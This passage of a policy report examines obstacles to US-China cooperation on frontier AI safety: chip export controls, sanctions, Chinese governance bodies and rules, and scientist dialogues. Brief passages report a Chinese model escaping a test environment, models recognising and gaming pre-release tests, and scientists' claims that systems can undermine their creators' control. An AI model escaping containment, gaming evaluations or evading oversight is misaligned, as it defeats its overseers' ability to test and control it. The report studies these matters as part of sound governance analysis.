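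Washington argues that restricting chip rentals is a logical extension of the existing controls, since a company that may not buy the chips should not be able to rent them either. It fears that Chinese developers could use the computing power to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Beijing objects that the United States has stretched the concept of national security too far and is interfering in China's trade with other countries. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

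The Bureau previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, concludes that the Bureau now appears to be claiming more authority than before, although the Bureau maintains that supplying chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023. The firm's reading does not weaken the security argument, but it lends some support to Beijing's complaint that Washington applies the controls arbitrarily.

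The rule also shows that American policy can change with domestic politics, so Chinese negotiators can hardly know how long any American position will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule came shortly after Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. In a post quoted by VOA, Rush Doshi, a former White House official, said the controversy around Huang had driven the decision.

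Chip controls do not prevent talks on safety, but they can dominate the agenda. On the day the rule took effect, Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and called for coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the disagreement over hardware would affect the two governments' first dialogue on AI. Beijing also has a reason to offer cooperation on safety in return for chips, though Washington would then have to give up something it regards as a security measure.

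The limit probably does little to hinder testing, because testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training one. The rule may cause more trouble with third countries, because Washington is treating some of its partners in AI governance as possible routes for smuggling. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, a founding member of the testing network, and to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which will host the AI summit in 2028, though certain approved organisations there are exempt.

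### Zhipu AI and the Entity List

Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are both on the US Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to provide them with controlled American goods, software or technology.

Zhipu's case is awkward for anyone who wants Chinese companies to take on safety duties. Zhipu accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, yet it is now under these restrictions, and the September advisory accuses it of copying American models. A company can promise to measure its models' risks and still worry the US government for other reasons, but other Chinese developers can see that signing such a promise does not protect them from sanctions.

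Zhipu's commitments still apply despite the listing. It can publish a safety framework or let outsiders test its models without receiving anything from the United States. The list does not forbid conversation, so an American tester could discuss a published benchmark with Zhipu's engineers, but would need legal advice before giving them controlled software or unpublished technical information. Bucknall and colleagues note that national guidance may ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists. A cautious university may decide that even a legal collaboration is not worth the effort.

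Ownership can complicate the checks. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed organisations. A laboratory owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would have been covered, even if it was not listed itself. After trade negotiations with China, the Bureau suspended this extension until 10 November 2026 but kept the original listings in force, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

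### Which obstacles would survive better relations?

The legal restrictions would be the easiest to relax. Washington has already suspended the ownership rule as part of a trade deal, and its January decision on the H200 loosened chip controls without abolishing them. It could also remove a company from the Entity List or license a particular project.

Congress, however, could resist a relaxation of export controls even if Trump and Xi agreed on one. The House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access to American technology in January 2026, and VOA reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of its committee on China, welcomed the November rule. Holland & Knight observe that scrutiny of chip exports is growing in both parties.

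The dispute over copying would probably outlast an improvement in relations too, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with DeepSeek and Zhipu and want to protect expensive models. Agreed limits on the use of test transcripts might reassure the two American companies if they could detect a breach.

Friendlier relations would do least to reduce the sensitivity of tests for weapons and cyberattacks, since Washington hesitated to share new models even with Britain. A narrow arrangement like the Open Skies Treaty would be a realistic gain. That treaty's members allowed observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of limited resolution. Similarly, testers could confirm that a developer had carried out an agreed test without receiving the questions that broke the model's safeguards.

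## Obstacles on the Chinese side: political choices, institutions and disclosure

Even if the United States lifted its sanctions, China might still reject common rules for frontier AI, as it declined the Ministerial Statement in Seoul in May 2024. China's general statements on AI governance offer some clues to its reasons, though governments present their motives favorably in such statements.

### What Beijing asks for

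Twelve days before the Bletchley Park summit, China published its own programme, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Its central demand is that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In other words, other governments should not treat China differently because the Communist Party rules it.

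China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. American chip controls fit the description of coercive measures well. The Bletchley Park testing agreement only loosely fits that of an exclusive group, because it kept China out of a discussion but did not stop any Chinese company from building a model.

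Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, repeated the complaint in September 2026, writing that certain nations use national security as a pretext to limit other countries' access to advanced equipment, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Chen also raised security concerns himself, warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos endanger China's critical infrastructure.

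Beijing wants global AI governance to go through the United Nations, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls the "main channel". This also suits China's interests, because no host can assign its delegate to a separate session at the UN, and many members are developing countries that, like China, want easier access to technology.

Both documents also deal with safety. In 2023 China called for tests based on risk levels, human control of AI at all times, and joint action against its misuse by terrorists. In 2025 it added emergency responses, the sharing of information on safety threats, and platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. If Brazil and China did this, a developer that had passed a test in Shanghai would not have to repeat it in São Paulo. Brazil would first need to know that the Chinese test measured the same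 thing as its own. The testing network makes such comparisons without China.

However, only one of the Action Plan's thirteen points is mainly about safety, and that point mentions no severe dangers such as biological weapons. Most of the others are about infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries.

The two documents are not enough to establish whether China talks about fairness in order to avoid constraints, as a sceptic could conclude. They place no enforceable duty on anyone, so a government could have published them whether it wanted strict rules or none. China's decisions on texts that other governments presented to it are better evidence.

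### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on the military use of AI in 2023. China attended the second and third summits but declined to endorse the text from either one. The table is based on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
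|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

China sent a government delegation to Seoul and attended the ministerial dialogue, but then declined to endorse the blueprint, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The blueprint was not binding, but government representatives called it more action-oriented than the earlier Call to Action, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

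Beijing gave no public reason at the time. The day after the summit, a Chinese broadcaster asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about China's participation. In her answer, published in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she listed China's principles for AI governance and said that other parties had recognised them, but did not mention the blueprint.

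The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that China's motives included its wish to compete with the United States in bringing AI into its armed forces and its preference for agreements made at the UN. The nuclear wording may have been a more specific obstacle. The signatories promised to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and the White House had disclosed that China had so far refused such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

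Two UN resolutions help to test these explanations. The Dutch and South Korean governments, which had launched the summits, sponsored the first, a 2024 resolution on military AI in general. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China submitted its views under the resolution in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). This supports Beijing's claim that it prefers the UN, since it was willing to work there on a subject that the same two governments had raised in Seoul.

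The second resolution, from 2025, covered the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. China's preference for the UN cannot explain why it withheld support for a UN resolution. Like the other nuclear powers, including the United States, it probably wanted to keep its options open on nuclear weapons.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, China again took part but did not sign the declaration. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. According to the ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he called for relevant weapon systems to remain under human control at all times and for rules based on broad consensus. He also said China would not join an arms race in AI. The account includes no reason for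 China's refusal to sign.

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, did offer reasons, though he was not speaking for the government. He thought that China found the phrase "responsible use" too vague and that it feared the declaration would preserve Western countries' lead. He added that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems, thus admitting fairly openly that avoiding constraints was part of the motive. He also argued that neither China nor the United States could verify whether the other was keeping its word, so each would fear being the only one to hold back.

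Jin's first two objections are hard to reconcile, because a text too vague to bind anyone can hardly constrain China. He could reply that vague principles may become binding later, as some of the voluntary commitments from the AI summits did in Europe. The low number of signatures also had causes unrelated to China. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several attendees, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate.

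China has behaved similarly in both series of summits. It endorsed the modest Call to Action in The Hague and the broad declarations of Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but declined the more specific military blueprint and the Ministerial Statement on thresholds. This suggests that Beijing avoids specific commitments. But China also declined the A Coruña text, which fits this pattern poorly if Jin was right that the text was vague. South Korea, an American ally, hosted both meetings that produced the more specific texts, so Beijing may have objected to who drafted them as much as to what they contained.

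### Who can speak for China on AI safety

Several bodies share responsibility for AI in China, and the officials who travel to summits seldom work for the one that regulates developers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while the powerful ones often have little experience or interest in such talks. The table draws on Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue. He warns that outsiders have a poor understanding of the rivalries inside the Chinese bureaucracy and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

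| Body | Main role in AI policy | Limits as a partner in safety talks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Takes the lead on binding AI rules; runs registration and testing of models before release | Works mainly at home, with little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy among ministries | Has no formal, public mandate to coordinate, and outsiders cannot tell how well it does so |
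| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects | Has only an indirect role in domestic AI rules |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees AI in industry; its institutes set standards and test models | Usually co-signs the AI rules that the cyberspace regulator leads on |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy; its arms control department coordinates the subject | Does not supervise Chinese developers |

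The Communist Party sits above all five and holds the real political power, through its own commissions and through committees inside the ministries. The cyberspace regulator is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

China's delegate at Bletchley Park was Wu Zhaohui of the science ministry, a former AI scientist. He was well qualified to discuss the technology, but his ministry did not supervise what developers had to test. An official of the same rank from the same ministry went to New Delhi. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who went to Paris, had more authority, including oversight of the industry ministry. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at leaders' level. The choice of delegate therefore depended partly on how the host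 had treated China.

Suppose ministers at a summit want every developer to report within 72 hours when a model breaks out of a test environment. A Chinese vice minister of science can welcome the idea, but the cyberspace regulator would probably have to write the rule, and the industry ministry and the planning commission would want a say in it. If the host circulates the wording three days before the summit, the delegate may have no instructions beyond the general principles that Beijing published years ago. The delegate's caution would look like opposition, even if nobody in Beijing objected to the idea.

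Divided responsibility for AI is a greater obstacle with China than with other governments because outsiders find it harder to learn who has the final say. Other governments also divide the subject among agencies, and Washington has reversed its position more than once. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, for example, China's planning commission and other departments issued an action plan on cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that on the same day China released a plan on AI ethics and risk management, prepared under the guidance of the industry ministry. A foreign government that wanted to discuss common tests would not know from these plans whom to approach.

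CnAISDA's place in this system is uncertain too, although Sheehan heard that it answers to the planning commission. He reports that foreign contacts had told China the testing network would not consider inviting it until it had its own institute.

### Frontier risks in Chinese rules

China could regulate frontier risks at home without signing anything abroad. Its most detailed guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two organisations under the cyberspace regulator released it: TC260, which writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

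The drafters pair risks with technical countermeasures, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The drafters warn that terrorists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advise developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. They propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against a loss of human control. They also warn that flaws in an open-weight model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can retrain such a model. They recommend little more than better assessment in response to these open-weight risks, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

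The framework is not binding, but TC260 can turn such guidance into standards quickly. It released the first version in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use. China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* describes a draft whose risk categories mirror the framework's.

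Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing wrote the framework mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, one week before the UN General Assembly, which would have been a better venue for diplomacy. Its domestic audience makes the framework stronger evidence of official thinking than the statements China writes for foreign governments.

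These risks are not necessarily a high priority. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer likewise judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, and that China lags behind the United States in testing for frontier dangers.

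China's binding rules have focused on other subjects, above all political content. The regulator makes companies register their models and test them before release, mainly to prevent forbidden statements. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that officials who can enforce these rules could also require tests for catastrophic dangers, as California, New York and the European Union do. If so, neither legal authority nor administrative capacity is the obstacle. The argument is persuasive about enforcement, but testing models for biological weapons risks requires different experts from those who test for banned political opinions.

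The 2026 rules have moved somewhat closer to frontier risks. A binding regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July, covers services that offer continuous emotional interaction, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). It protects children and other users but has little to do with catastrophic risks. In May, three government bodies issued a more relevant policy on AI agents. Outlook India reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

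China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. A general AI law is further away. The national legislature included the subject in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

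None of these measures yet requires developers to test whether a frontier model could help with weapons and to withhold it if it fails the test. But Chinese regulators describe many of the same dangers that the ministers discussed in Seoul, so disagreement about the risks is unlikely to be the main reason China did not join that statement.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would require a licence to export some of these and ban the export of others. The proposal contains something close to the thresholds that China did not sign up to in Seoul.

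ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

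The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations by then, a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models already exceeded the second.

These tests measure size and success, which are only rough signs of danger. The proposed bans target dangerous capabilities more directly. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that they would cover AI with high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. In Seoul, the ministers had also singled out models that get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission.

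For example, a Chinese developer might train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters using 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The model is below both numerical limits, but if it ranks eighth in the world for performance, the developer needs a licence to export it. If tests then show that it often escapes from a sealed environment, the developer may not export it at all. A bank in Shanghai could still use it, because the controls apply only to exports.

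China's commerce ministry says its proposed export controls are meant to prevent misuse of AI, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Safety is unlikely to be the only motive, since the proposal also covers solar and biomedical technology. ChinaTalk believes the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities mainly to protect state security.

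The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's stated principles. In 2023 China opposed barriers to AI development and called for AI technology to be made available to the public on open-source terms. If China can now withhold a model because foreigners could misuse it, Beijing will find it harder to dismiss the same argument from Washington as a pretext. The ministries have reduced the conflict by exempting technology that is already public and offering simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. How restrictive the rules are will depend on how readily officials grant those licences.

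The ministries gave the public a month to comment on the draft, but an interim requirement to register planned exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. Beijing will therefore learn what companies plan to send abroad before it finalizes the rules.

### What Chinese developers do and what outsiders can check

Some companies changed their models before the export rules were final. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI were weaker at cyber offence and better at cyber defence. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. Z.AI (Zhipu AI) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the model's weights in August.

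Removing a capability is especially useful in an open-weight model. A user who runs the model on a private computer can remove its refusals of dangerous requests, but has a harder time adding knowledge that the developer left out. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing offensive cyber material from training strikes a good, though not perfect, balance between cost and effectiveness.

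Chinese developers had good reason to act. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, but did not then attack other companies' websites. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

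To check a claim that a model has become less dangerous, an outsider would need to know which tests the developer ran, how the model scored before and after the change, and whether the testers tried to get around its safeguards. A developer can satisfy the Chinese regulator without publishing any of this. The safety frameworks promised in Seoul could have provided some of this information. AI Frontiers reported that the Chinese signatories, like some companies elsewhere, had not fulfilled their commitments by October 2025.

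Open weights partly make up for missing reports, because foreign testers can download a model and examine it without the developer's permission. For access to closed American models, they depend on the company and, as Britain learned in September 2026, on the US government. But testers can download an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies.

Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This makes misuse harder because attackers cannot run and modify the full model on their own machines, but it also prevents foreign institutes from doing so. If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, governments abroad will depend much more on what the companies publish and on whether Beijing lets outsiders test their models.

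## Scientists as a channel between China and the West

Chinese delegates at a summit need instructions from several ministries, but Chinese scientists can discuss the same dangers with Western colleagues at unofficial meetings, which diplomats call "track two". Researchers and former officials speak for themselves at these meetings, so they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not, and nothing they sign binds their governments.

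Chinese and American researchers might agree in private on what counts as a model copying itself without permission, then explain the definition to the officials they advise at home. If the two governments later negotiate a ban on such copying, both delegations can start from a definition that their own experts accept. This channel fails if the officials ignore the advice, or if the advice reaches only a ministry that has no part in the talks. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957.

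DigiChina notes that governments resolved in the Bletchley Declaration to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The testing network does not fit that description well without China. But Chinese scientists have taken part in three other international efforts.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

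A team of independent writers summarises the published research. Outside specialists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts, and the writers decide what to change. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes rules that let the writers record dissent where experts continue to disagree. The UK government modelled the principles for this process partly on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the nominees here only give advice. China's nominee therefore cannot veto a finding, and his nomination does not mean that Beijing endorses the findings.

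The nominee is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also sits on a Chinese national committee on AI governance (Singapore Conference on AI, *Yi ZENG*, 2025). The table compares the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) with the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 96 experts | More than 100 experts |
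| Countries with a nominee | 30, including China and the United States | 29, including China but not the United States |
| Senior advisers from Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |
| Writers from Concordia AI in Beijing | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Chinese companies among the reviewers | Zhipu AI | None |

The United States is the only country that had a nominee on the panel in 2025 but not in 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice listing the panel, still named a US Commerce Department official in July 2025. China therefore kept a formal role that the US government apparently gave up, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities.

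China kept its nominee even though the second edition covers less of what Beijing usually asks for. Bengio's first edition had a chapter on the gap between countries in AI research and development. The 2026 edition was narrowed to frontier risks and has no such chapter. One of its main findings, which matters as much to testers in China as to those in Britain, is that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it.

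Neither edition recommends any policy, so only the findings could have influenced government texts. Panel members are supposed to promote them in their own countries, but no clause in a Chinese rule or a summit declaration can be traced to the findings.

The New Delhi summit was a good opportunity for governments to act on the findings. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but his government's declaration contained none. The drafters had little time to use the new edition, but the 2025 edition had been available for a year. Bengio told *Transformer* that the ball was "in policymakers' hands".

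### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) recommend policy, which the Report does not. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. At each meeting, participants discuss the risks for a few days and sign a joint statement. IDAIS says its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

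In the first statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants held governments responsible for preventing the worst outcomes and restraining reckless competition. They became much more specific in Beijing in March 2024, when they proposed red lines. Developers should not build AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
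- seek power
- deceive their creators
- help someone build weapons of mass destruction
- conduct cyberattacks

The signatories included Bengio, Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and two people from Chinese companies: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Two months later, Zhipu accepted the company commitments in Seoul. Zhipu's leadership seems to have taken the subject seriously, but the meeting may not be why it signed in Seoul.

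The meeting in Venice that September dealt with how to enforce the red lines. The statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers be required to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the standards, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) adds that the scientists wanted independent audits and research into ways to verify safety claims.

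For example, a developer in Hangzhou would have to convince the Chinese regulator that its new model can't copy itself to another computer. American officials would not see the model, but they would know that the regulator had used an agreed method. If the regulator approved the model without testing it, other countries could close their markets to it. Beijing might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors. But outsiders would need a way to find out if the regulator had skipped the test, so the scientists called for more research on verification.

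In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. By the participants' account, developers had reached or come close to one of the Beijing red lines within sixteen months. The scientists called for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that others can verify.

Chinese officials heard these proposals. The scientists met senior officials after the meetings in both Beijing and Shanghai, and IDAIS reports that those in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement. This is the organisers' account, and it does not show that the officials adopted the proposals.

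Outside the scientists' own statements, the clearest trace of the meetings is in CnAISDA's launch proposals. The Venice meeting discussed "early warning thresholds", and Fu Ying was among the signatories. Five months later she presented CnAISDA in Paris, and its proposals included such thresholds. The shared phrase and participant make a connection likely, though CnAISDA is not the government.

No such link can be shown for government texts. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 and China's draft export controls of October 2026 both cover models that copy themselves. The scientists had proposed banning the development of such systems, whereas China's draft would ban only their export. Researchers had also discussed the danger of self-copying for years, so officials could have taken the idea from many other sources.

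The scientists' meeting is unlikely to have influenced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, because officials had almost certainly finished drafting the plan by the time the meeting ended on 25 July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the plan was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, held on 26–28 July. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the first two IDAIS statements in a footnote, but this does not commit any government.

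### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Yi Zeng took part in a conference hosted by Singapore on what AI safety researchers should work on. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the resulting Singapore Consensus as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. According to the Singapore Conference on AI, in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers wanted to identify technical research that experts broadly consider valuable, so that funders and laboratories could better direct their efforts.

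Governments can accept a list of research topics more easily than red lines. Laboratories in Beijing and Boston can look for better ways to detect deception in a model, publish their findings and use each other's results without either country accepting a limit on its developers. As with testing, though, agreement on a topic does not mean that everyone will share their results.

The Consensus is clearly linked to only one government, Singapore's, which hosted the conference and published the document. Any influence on other governments would be hard to trace, because a science ministry could fund work from the list without mentioning it. The Consensus has no demonstrable link to any Chinese government text.

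### The NeurIPS dispute

Scientists also need ordinary contact, such as reviewing each other's papers and meeting at conferences. In March 2026, American sanctions disrupted such contact at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose foundation is based in California.

On 23 March the organisers published a handbook for authors that linked to a US government tool for searching sanctions lists. The tool covered far more organisations than the foundation had to exclude. Baptista's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* reported that the policy effectively barred Chinese companies such as Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

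Chinese scientific societies reacted within days, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 25 March the China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or reviewing for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organisers corrected the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend, and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as qualifying research in its own programmes.

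Some researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports.

The organisers apologised on 27 March and changed the link. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal duties. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, applies to "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations on one US sanctions list. NeurIPS may not review, edit or publish their work, or that of anyone it reasonably believes to represent them or be affiliated with them. It will consider papers from everyone else. Being on the Entity List, as Zhipu AI is, does not by itself exclude an institution's researchers.

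The organisers narrowed the restriction but did not abolish it. Global Times quotes the original clause as already naming only Specially Designated Nationals. If the quotation is accurate, the link caused most of the alarm. The China Computer Federation had demanded equal rights for all institutions, which NeurIPS could not grant without a licence or a change in American law. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested to The Transmitter that the organisers should at least say whether they had asked for exemptions. The US Treasury set a precedent for a change in 2004, when it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

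Excluding Chinese institutions on a large scale would damage the whole field. According to an analysis in cnyes' *AI研究格局巨變*, mainland China accounted for 43.7 per cent of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another leading conference, and the United States for 31.9 per cent.

Researchers who are allowed to submit conference papers can still have trouble attending. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese authors submitted the most papers to that conference, but that visa problems kept many of them away. The US government has also investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists at American universities, according to Baptista. The Chinese government can restrict travel as well, and reportedly stopped two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

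### Does agreement among scientists bring a political agreement closer?

Some of the Chinese participants are well connected. Fu Ying was a senior diplomat, and Xue Lan heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Their views are also fairly close to Beijing's official statements. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, quotes Chinese officials calling for an international institution to govern AI. An optimist could conclude that the scientists have already worked out the details of an agreement that both sides want in principle.

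But some of the same people recur across these efforts, so the number of joint statements overstates how many people agree. Yao and Zhang signed all four IDAIS statements and advised on both editions of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the Report, helped to found IDAIS and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. These meetings also attract people who already worry about severe risks. The cnyes article describes Chinese researchers in general as more interested in performance and engineering than in debates about AI safety.

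The participants' lack of authority is a greater weakness. Chinese officials reportedly welcomed red lines on weapons and self-copying in March 2024, but in May China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which singled out closely related dangers. Western governments do not simply follow their scientists either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a 2026 UN meeting on AI, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

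The scientists' agreement is therefore poor evidence that a political one is near. It does suggest that the two sides can describe the dangers in the same terms, since the participants signed the red lines in both English and Chinese. Officials in the US-China talks agreed on in September 2026 could start from those terms, but they would still have to decide who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

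Participants who also test models or write standards may have the most immediate influence. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology among the signatories in Shanghai. The academy already evaluates models, so they could try some of the statement's proposals on safety evaluation there without waiting for a treaty.

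## Direct talks between the United States and China

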